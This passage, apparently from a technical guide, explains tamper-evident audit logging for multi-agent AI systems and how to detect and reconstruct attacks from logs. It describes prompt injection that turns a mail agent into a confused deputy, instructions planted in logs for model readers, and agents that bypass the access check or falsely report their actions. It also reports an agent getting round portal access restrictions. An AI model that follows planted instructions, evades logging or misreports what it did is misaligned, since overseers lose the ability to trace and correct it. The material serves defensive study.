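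| 42 | 10:00:05 | Mail agent | User | Read booking record | none | refuse | No rule matches | 41 |
| 43 | 10:01:30 | Administrator | Administrator | Change permission | mail agent may read booking record until 10:10 | allow | Administrator may change permissions | 42 |
| 44 | 10:01:34 | Mail agent | User | Read booking record | none | allow | Permission from entry 43 | 41 |
| 45 | 10:01:40 | Mail agent | User | Send email | hash of recipient and text | allow | Mail agent may send email | 41 |

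The table omits the separate entries for the results. The system should also log that the mail agent's permission expired at 10:10, since an automatic expiry is a permission change.

Without entry 42, an investigator couldn't tell why the administrator granted the permission. Denials are also the clearest sign that an agent is trying to get access it doesn't have. If the search agent asked for every one of the payments agent's records and the system refused each time, a log of only allowed requests would include none of those attempts. Agent OS Kernel logs denials, but some newer systems don't. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a kernel for agents on personal computers, which doesn't log the requests it rejects. In one of Zhang's tests, the kernel received 20 requests and logged only the 15 that were within the limits.

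Logging denials gives a misbehaving agent a way to fill the disk. A system that fails closed would then stop working, so the operator should limit how many requests each agent can make per minute.

The log needs the original requester field because the other fields may not distinguish the user's hotel bill from the stranger's invoice. The access check should copy this field from the parent entry so that an agent can't fill it in. If the stranger's email caused the payment during a task the user had set, the field will still contain "user", so the log also needs some record of what the agent had read.

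*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log that stores hashes of the documents an agent retrieved. It records the action the model proposed separately from the action the system executed, which would reveal the mismatches that Santos-Grueiro found in security advisories. If a person approved the action, the entry contains the prompt that person saw. The log omits the model's reasoning, partly because it may contain private information and because some model providers may prohibit logging it.

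### Who may write and read the log

Only the access check should write these entries, and no agent should be able to edit or delete them. The 2024 AIOS paper lists a library function, `logEvent()`, which records events "for debugging and auditing". If agents can call it, the system should store their entries separately, because those entries are only the agents' own reports of what happened. The administrator who changes permissions shouldn't be able to edit the log either, since it is the main evidence of any misuse of that power.

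Read access to the log needs its own restrictions. The log contains data from every agent, so an agent that could read it would bypass every privilege group. Even an entry that omits message contents shows who contacted whom and which files exist.

Hashing doesn't hide an argument that has few possible values. A payment of up to $500 has 50,000 possible values in cents, and a computer can hash all of them in well under a second to find the one that matches. A keyed hash such as HMAC prevents this as long as the key stays secret. Passwords and access tokens shouldn't be in the log in any form.

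Encryption can give different readers access to different entries. In Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, the key for each entry depends partly on the entry's type. An accountant could receive only the keys for payment entries, and could then read those entries but not alter them. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand needs only three keys.

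Redaction is harder once the log is protected against alteration, because removing a passport number from an old entry looks the same as tampering. The solution is to put only a hash of the sensitive text in the log and store the encrypted text elsewhere. The operator can then delete the text without changing the log.

Deleting only an event's key may not erase anything, because someone may be able to recreate the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues' design derives each event's key from a key for a whole batch of events, and they warn that anyone with the batch key can recreate the event's key. The batch key comes from a master secret, so anyone with that secret can recreate the batch key too. Giving each event an unrelated random key would solve this, but the operator would have to store all those keys.

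#### Hostile text in entries

Operators increasingly have language models read logs, and the arguments in an entry may contain text that an attacker wrote. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) planted instructions in records of attacks and asked GPT-4o-mini to classify the records, summarise them or recommend a response. The planted instructions succeeded in 26.6 per cent of cases on average, and in 11.8 per cent with the strongest defence tested. Summaries were the most vulnerable, and they often left out the attack instead of calling it harmless, so a program searching for the word "harmless" would have missed the manipulation.

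That result came from one older model. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models that could read cloud logs and run commands to fix problems. The models ran a command planted in the logs exactly as written in anywhere from 0 per cent of trials (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2 per cent (Llama 3.3 70B). When told to report their findings without fixing anything, every model except Llama ran the command in under 2 per cent of trials, while Llama still ran it in 30 per cent. A model that reads the log should therefore have no tools that can change anything.

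Some systems also limit how much hostile text the model receives. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an auditing model that receives each record in a fixed format, with every string cut to 512 bytes, and is instructed never to obey anything in the record. The log should keep the full text for human investigators, because an attacker could put the important part after the first 512 bytes.

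### Hash chains

Access restrictions fail if an attacker takes over the machine that stores the log. The usual way to reveal changes is a hash chain, in which each hash covers the previous hash and the new entry. If H is the hash function, the chain for the five entries is:

```
h41 = H(h40, entry 41)
h42 = H(h41, entry 42)
h43 = H(h42, entry 43)
h44 = H(h43, entry 44)
h45 = H(h44, entry 45)
```

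*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a simple program that recalculates such a chain from the beginning and reports the first entry that doesn't match. The chain's first entry has no predecessor, so the program uses a fixed starting value.

Suppose the attacker changes entry 42 from "refuse" to "allow". The recalculated hash no longer matches the stored h42. If the attacker replaces h42 as well, the mismatch moves to h43, which depends on the old h42. But the hash function isn't secret, so the attacker can go on to recalculate every hash up to the end, and the altered log will pass. Cutting off the end is even easier, because entries 41 to 43 are a valid chain without the last two. The operator can detect these changes by keeping a copy of the latest hash where the attacker can't reach it:

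| Attacker's change | Check of the log alone | Check against an outside copy of h45 |
|---|---|---|
| Alters entry 42 | Fails at entry 42 | Fails |
| Alters entry 42 and recalculates h42 to h45 | Passes | Fails |
| Removes entries 44 and 45 | Passes | Fails |
| Replaces the whole log | Passes | Fails |

*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a defence for robots controlled by language models, periodically signs the latest hash or sends it to a separate service. An attacker can remove entries added since the last time this was done without being noticed, so the paper suggests doing it after every privileged action in a high-risk system. Sending the hash elsewhere is safer than only signing it, because an attacker could cut the log back to an older signed hash.

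Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine positions, but not at the final event, because no event follows it. The researchers can't have recalculated the later hashes, or the chain would have missed every edit. The chain also never detected a fork, in which the operator shows two people different logs that begin the same way. The full system detected all ten forks because it had published a hash of every batch of events on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls.

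### Keys that change after every entry

Schneier and Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) describes a method for protecting a log on a machine that rarely contacts a trusted one. The method is forward-secure, meaning that an attacker who steals today's key can't use it to forge yesterday's entries.

The logging machine and the trusted machine begin with the same secret key, A₀. For entry number j, the logging machine does the following:

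1. It calculates an encryption key from Aⱼ and the entry's type, and encrypts the entry.
2. It adds the encrypted entry to the hash chain, which gives a new hash, Yⱼ.
3. It calculates an authentication code from Yⱼ and Aⱼ, which nobody without Aⱼ could produce.
4. It calculates the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and permanently erases Aⱼ.

An attacker who breaks in after entry 45 finds only A₄₆. The attacker can't reverse the hash function to recover A₄₂, and so can't read entry 42 or write a convincing replacement. The trusted machine still has A₀, so it can calculate every key and check the log.

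The attacker can delete entries 44 and 45, but can't write a new entry 44 without A₄₄. A complete log ends with a closing entry, which the attacker can't add after entry 43 for the same reason, so the trusted machine will detect that entries are missing. If the attacker breaks into the logging machine in the short time before it erases A₄₅, entry 45 isn't protected.

The method doesn't protect anything that the machine logs after the break-in, because the attacker then controls what it writes. It also can't prevent deletion, because preventing that takes hardware such as a write-once disk or a printer. Schneier and Kelsey point out that a machine with a fast, reliable connection can send each entry to the trusted machine immediately. Most agent systems run on servers with such a connection, so their operators should first set up immediate sending. Changing keys are more useful for agents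 on a robot or laptop that is often offline.

### Merkle trees

To confirm one old entry with a hash chain, an auditor has to process all the entries between it and a hash the auditor trusts. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. The program hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one hash is left, called the root. For entries 41 to 44, with a, b, c and d as their hashes:

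root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d)).

To prove that entry 43 is in the log, the operator gives the auditor d and H(a, b). The auditor hashes entry 43 to get c, hashes c together with d, hashes H(a, b) together with the result, and compares the final hash with the published root. The proof contains two hashes for a log of four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of a million entries (slightly less than 2²⁰) therefore needs a proof of about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

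Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, built a tamper-evident log for 80 million events. A proof that one event was in the log took up 3 kilobytes, compared with about 800 megabytes for a hash chain. The prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or 10,500 if it didn't have to calculate the signatures itself.

Their tree also lets the operator prove that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's, unchanged. This matters because Crosby and Wallach don't trust the operator, who could otherwise rewrite the log and publish a new root. But someone has to ask for these proofs, and they stress that an operator can alter an entry without being caught if nobody will ever check it. Auditors also need to compare the roots they have received, or the operator could show each of them a different log.

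### Measured costs in agent systems

Three papers from 2026 report what such protection costs:

| System | Time per event | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Plain log without protection, measured by Bindschaedler and colleagues | 20.3 microseconds | 272 bytes per event |
| Agent Flight Recorder, with hash chain, Merkle trees and signatures | 47.6 microseconds | 512 bytes per event |
| PunkGo, with a Merkle tree | 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds | 448 bytes for a proof in a log of 10,000 events |
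| Notarized Agents, with receipts signed by the service that an agent calls | 0.45 milliseconds to create, 0.28 to check | just under half a kilobyte per receipt |

The times are medians and cover different amounts of work, so they can't be used to rank the systems. PunkGo's figure, for example, includes checking the request and writing to disk. All the times are much shorter than a model call of half a second or more. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their full system adds 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, but those are totals. It added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes compared with the plain log. Every hundredth event took about 30 milliseconds because the program then closed a batch and signed it.

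Scale could be a bigger problem than delay. PunkGo handled about 400 actions per second, which Zhang considers enough for one person's agents. Producing a proof took 19 milliseconds with 10,000 entries, and the time grew in proportion to the log's length because the program loaded every hash first. Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 entries as impractical. The slowdown is a fault in the program, since a Merkle proof needs only a few of the hashes.

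Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing the hashes for 100,000 events on a blockchain would cost $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on one of the cheaper networks built on top of it. They measured the computation required but assumed the prices. They recommend a blockchain only for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral party to hold the hashes. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits.

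### Missing and false entries

Hash chains, changing keys and Merkle trees protect an entry only after the system has written it. If the mail agent opens the booking record by a file path that bypasses the access check, the log has no entry for it, and every hash is still correct. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder does not detect such omissions. They suggest running the access check on hardware that lets outsiders verify which program it is running, which would make a bypass harder, but they haven't built this.

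A second source of evidence can reveal calls missing from the log. *Mandato* (2026) proposes counting the calls that reach the services behind the access check and looking for each one in the log, while testers restart components and cause outages. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that receives a call signs a receipt for it. If a card company has a receipt for a payment that isn't in the log, an agent has probably found a way to charge the card that bypasses the log. Receipts don't help with files an agent reads on its own machine, because there is no outside service to sign them.

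An entry can also be false when it is written. In PunkGo, the agent's own program runs a command and then reports the exit code and hashes of the input and output. The kernel checks that the report has the right format, but not that the command ran. A compromised agent could therefore delete a file and report that it had listed a folder, and the Merkle tree would preserve the false entry. The code that executes the request should write the entry instead, so that the log doesn't depend on the agent's report.

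### Storage and legal duties

Storage is cheap if the log contains hashes instead of full texts. Suppose 100 agents each make a request every ten seconds, day and night. Each request produces one entry for the decision and one for the result, both the size of those in the Agent Flight Recorder:

```
requests per day:   100 × 8,640             = 864,000
entries per day:    2 × 864,000             = 1,728,000
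storage per day:    1,728,000 × 512 bytes   ≈ 0.88 GB
storage, 183 days:  183 × 0.88 GB           ≈ 162 GB
```

After 183 days the log would have 316 million entries, and proving any one of them would take 29 hashes. Keeping the full text of requests as well would take far more space, adding about 3.2 terabytes at 20 kilobytes per request.

The period of 183 days comes from the European Union's AI Act, which requires logs for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems used in employment, education and access to essential services, so agents that screen job applicants may fall under the rules, while agents that only book travel probably don't. Three articles apply:

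- Article 12, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, requires that a high-risk system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitor it in use.
- Article 19, which covers the companies that provide these systems, requires them to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*.
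- Article 26 places the same duty on organisations that use the systems, as the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out.

Other laws, especially those on personal data, can change the six-month minimum. Article 12 specifies log contents in detail only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the times of each use and the identities of the people who verified the results. The article doesn't require hash chains or any other protection against tampering.

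These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, the date Zhang's paper gives, but the EU postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the postponement covers the parts of the Act containing all three articles.

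When the retention period ends, the operator has to delete old entries without giving an attacker a way to hide other deletions. Crosby and Wallach's tree allows this if the operator and the auditors agree beforehand which kinds of entry may be deleted. The operator can then delete those entries and prove that no others are missing.

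## Reading the log to detect and reconstruct an attack

An operator can use a log to detect an attack while it is under way or to reconstruct it afterwards. For detection, a program has to read entries within seconds, and someone must be able to halt the agent, revoke its credentials and cancel its queued actions. Missing entries matter less for detection, because a single suspicious entry can raise the alarm. Reconstruction can take days, but the log must be complete, since any missing entry may be the one that explains the attack. The log must also be protected against alteration and linked from request to request.

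A log helps prevent harm only if a person or program acts on it in time. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) contrasts two incidents. In the first, during the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity exercise, monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the source of traffic, and staff contained the incident within an hour. In the second, an OpenAI agent got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026, but nobody notified the agency, Services Australia, until 10 September, 84 days later.

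Detection that takes even an hour is too slow to stop a card payment. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an average detection and response time of 15 hours, from a survey of 600 chief information security officers by the security company Trellix. Because the system writes each log entry before executing the request, a detector could hold each payment until it has examined the entry. But the detector would then be part of the access check, and each false alarm would delay a legitimate payment.

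### Patterns to search for

| Pattern in the log | Attack it suggests | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents are refused the same resource within minutes | An attacker is looking for an agent that has the right | The resource has moved, or a permission has expired |
| A permission changes, and the agent that gained it reads the data at once | Privilege escalation | An administrator granted access for a task |
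| A newly added agent reads many histories | Someone has installed a malicious agent or reused an old identity | The agent's job is to summarise the others' work |
| A sensitive tool call follows a chain of requests that began with outside content | A confused deputy | The user asked an agent to pay a bill that came by email |

The program should count refusals by resource as well as by agent. If injected text reaches three agents and each is refused the payments agent's history once, the count for each agent may be only one, but the count for that history will be three.

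The second pattern also matches the legitimate example in the previous section, where the mail agent read the booking record four seconds after the administrator allowed it. The search must therefore also check who made the change and which request prompted it. If an agent changed its own rights, that should trigger an immediate alarm, while a change by an administrator after a refused request may only need a routine review.

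### Why a confused deputy leaves only permitted entries

A confused deputy has every right that it uses, so a search for refusals finds nothing. Suppose the user asks for a summary of new mail, and one of six new emails contains a stranger's invoice for $480. The log might contain these entries, all with the user as the original requester:

| No. | Time | Requester | Operation and target | Decision | Parent |
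|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 14:00:00 | Travel agent | Send message to mail agent | allow | User's request |
| 71 | 14:00:03 | Mail agent | Read six new emails | allow | 70 |
| 72 | 14:00:10 | Mail agent | Send message to payments agent | allow | 70 |
| 73 | 14:00:14 | Payments agent | Read travel agent's history | allow | 72 |
| 74 | 14:00:19 | Payments agent | Charge $480 to the card | allow | 72 |
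| 75 | 14:00:21 | Mail agent | Send summary to travel agent | allow | 70 |

Without the last column, entry 74 looks like any hotel payment. The parent numbers lead from the charge to the mail agent's message, then to the travel agent's message and the user's request for a summary. A genuine hotel payment would lead back to a request to book a trip.

The parent numbers alone don't lead to the stranger's email, because the mail agent read it in entry 71, which is not in the chain behind the payment. A search program must therefore also list what each agent in the chain read during the task before making its request. It can then flag the payment because the mail agent had read outside text. Like SEAgent, it would also flag genuine bills, so a person still has to compare the payment with what the user asked for.

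The system must fill in the parent number, since a deceived agent could give the wrong one. This is difficult if the payments agent handles a hotel booking and the mail agent's message in the same conversation, because the system may be unable to determine which of them led to the charge. Giving the agent a separate session for each incoming message solves this, although the agent then loses the context of its other work.

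### Reconstructing the payment

Suppose the user notices the $480 charge on a card statement three weeks later. An investigator first checks the log against the outside copy of its latest hash, then works through the entries:

1. *Find the charge.* A search for card payments of $480 on that date returns entry 74.
2. *Trace it back.* The parent numbers lead to the user's request for a summary, which didn't require a payment.
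3. *Find where the payment was introduced.* The message in entry 70 asks only for a summary. The message in entry 72 asks the payments agent to settle an overdue invoice, so the mail agent added the payment.
4. *Find the source.* The mail agent had just read six emails. Only one contains an invoice, and its account number matches the one in the arguments of entry 74.
5. *Check for a change in rights.* The log contains no permission change that made the payment possible, so the operator should add a check on who receives the money.
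6. *Trace the effects forward.* The payments agent read the travel agent's history in entry 73. The investigator checks whether the passport number appears in any later message, then removes the stranger's text from every history and memory that now contains it.

The third and fourth steps require the texts themselves. If the log contains only hashes, the investigator can confirm a suspected email but can't discover an unknown one. If the operator deleted the separately stored texts after a week, the investigator could get no further than a message from the mail agent, without knowing what it said. Goli points out that without a record of an agent's inputs, investigators can establish what it did but can't reliably establish what influenced it.

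The matching account number is strong evidence that the email caused the payment, but not proof. The investigator can test this by running the mail agent several times with the email and several times without it, in a copy of the system that can't charge a real card.

### A million requests and ten attacks

Suppose a system receives a million requests a day, 10 of them hostile. This is a realistic volume, since the 100 agents in the earlier storage example made 864,000. A detector catches 99 per cent of hostile requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones:

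```
true alarms:     0.99  × 10         = 9.9
false alarms:    0.001 × 999,990    ≈ 1,000
share genuine:   9.9 / 1,009.9      ≈ 1%
```

Only about one alarm in a hundred is genuine. At five minutes each, reviewing a day's alarms takes 84 hours, which is full-time work for more than ten people. With so few genuine alarms, reviewers will probably start dismissing them, much as users of coding agents approve nearly every permission prompt.

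Catching the remaining 1 per cent of attacks would add only one true alarm every ten days. Reducing false alarms matters far more:

| What the detector checks | False-alarm rate | True alarms per day | False alarms per day | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All million requests | 0.1% | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| All million requests | 0.001% | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| Only 20,000 sensitive requests, which include all 10 attacks | 0.1% | 9.9 | 20 | 33% |

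The third row is the easiest to achieve, because the operator only has to choose which requests are sensitive, such as payments and permission changes. But the detector would then miss an attack made up only of ordinary reads.

A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If their errors were independent, both would flag the same harmless request only about once a day. In practice, both are likely to flag a request that is unusual but genuine. The operator can also group alarms by the user request behind them, so that a reviewer sees the mail agent's message and the payment as one case.

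### Finding the responsible agent and step

Tracing a chain by hand is slow, so researchers have tested whether language models can do it, mostly on ordinary failures rather than attacks. The model reads the log of a failed multi-agent run and has to name the responsible agent and the decisive step, usually the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, contains 184 such failures. The best method in the first tests identified the agent in 53.5 per cent of cases but the exact step in only 14.2 per cent.

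The task was difficult partly because the records contained only what the agents had written. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21 per cent of these failures from such records. They built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failures that also records the agents' inputs, their configurations and the system's design. With the full record, a model that could search it identified the responsible agent in 65.9 per cent of cases and the step in 30.3 per cent. Without the inputs and background information, the rates fell to 54 and 17 per cent. This is a good reason for operators to store the full texts, even though they take more space.

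The method found the step in 33.3 per cent of cases when it could also rerun parts of the failed task. These tests gave the model the correct answer to the original task, which an investigator may not have. Without that answer, searching the record alone found the step in 26.1 per cent of cases.

*Who&When Pro* uses artificial failures so that the right answer is certain. Its 12,326 runs each repeat a successful run exactly up to some point, after which the researchers inject an error. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, compared recent models and methods on all three benchmarks. The best scores in their comparison come from several different systems:

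| Benchmark | Responsible agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built agent systems | 68.4% | 29.3% |
| Who&When, automatically generated systems | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| Who&When Pro | 69.4% | 72.4% |
| TraceElephant | 70.8% | 38.4% |

Three of the four agent scores come from a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which Su and colleagues trained while improving the software around it. The comparison doesn't include the leading 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which may do better.

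The high step score on Who&When Pro probably reflects the artificial errors. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in that benchmark that help a model guess the faulty step. On AFTraj, another benchmark, a simple classifier that read one turn at a time did worse than GPT-4.1 on natural failures and matched it overall only because it did better on injected errors.

An approximate answer can still save an investigator time. In *DeFA* (2026), three models that read the Who&When records one step at a time found the exact step in 22 to 27 per cent of cases, but came within three steps of it in 59 to 61 per cent. In those cases, an investigator would need to read at most seven steps instead of the whole record.

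*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates a procedure much like the reconstruction of the $480 payment. The system starts from the visible failure and works backward through the steps whose output later steps used. It then goes forward through those steps and marks where an error entered, spread, changed or was corrected. A separate search looks for agents stuck in a loop. The two searches produce up to four candidates, and a model judges which repair would have prevented the failure. The system beat the previous best step scores on the two parts of Who&When by 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points.

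Attributing a deliberate attack is harder than attributing the failures in these tests. The researchers knew that each run had failed, but a successful attack may still leave the user's task complete, as when the mail agent delivers its summary. Nobody had tried to mislead the model that read the log, but an attacker can plant text there to do so, as Pandey and Bhujang did. An attack can also begin in one session and take effect in another, so the log of a single run may not include the attack's source.

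Another problem is that Chen and colleagues hold an agent responsible if it should have caught an earlier mistake and didn't. For the stranger's invoice, this rule could identify the payments agent, which would help a developer but not someone looking for the attacker. Even for ordinary failures, experts don't always agree on the cause. In the first round of labelling TraceElephant, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore allows a failure to have several causes. An investigator can use a model to suggest where to look, but should check its answer against the parent numbers and the stored texts.

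### What organisations can audit

Forty per cent of organisations have been unable to reconstruct an AI agent's actions, according to a report by the security company Palo Alto Networks, summarised in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (Pogorelec, 2026). In the financial sector, the figure is 46 per cent. The report also found that 53 per cent of engineers log agents' actions under their own identities or personal access tokens. An investigator reading those logs may be unable to tell whether a person or an agent made a request.

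Illumio, which sells software for limiting what computers on a network can reach, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets. Zorz reported the results in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (October 2026). Eighty-four per cent said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49 per cent could see and audit every action an agent takes. Seventy per cent let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, though their agents may still need approval for other actions.

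*Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 24 per cent of respondents to the same survey said that, over the past year, AI had accessed data it should not have reached, and the same share said it had produced or triggered an unauthorised action. These figures are self-reported, and an organisation that can't audit its agents may not know about every incident. Illumio and Palo Alto Networks also have a commercial interest in showing that current controls are inadequate.

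In the survey, 69 per cent agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat, but only 25 per cent named a defined list of permitted actions as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any option. The survey also found that 26 per cent were comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access permissions without supervision.
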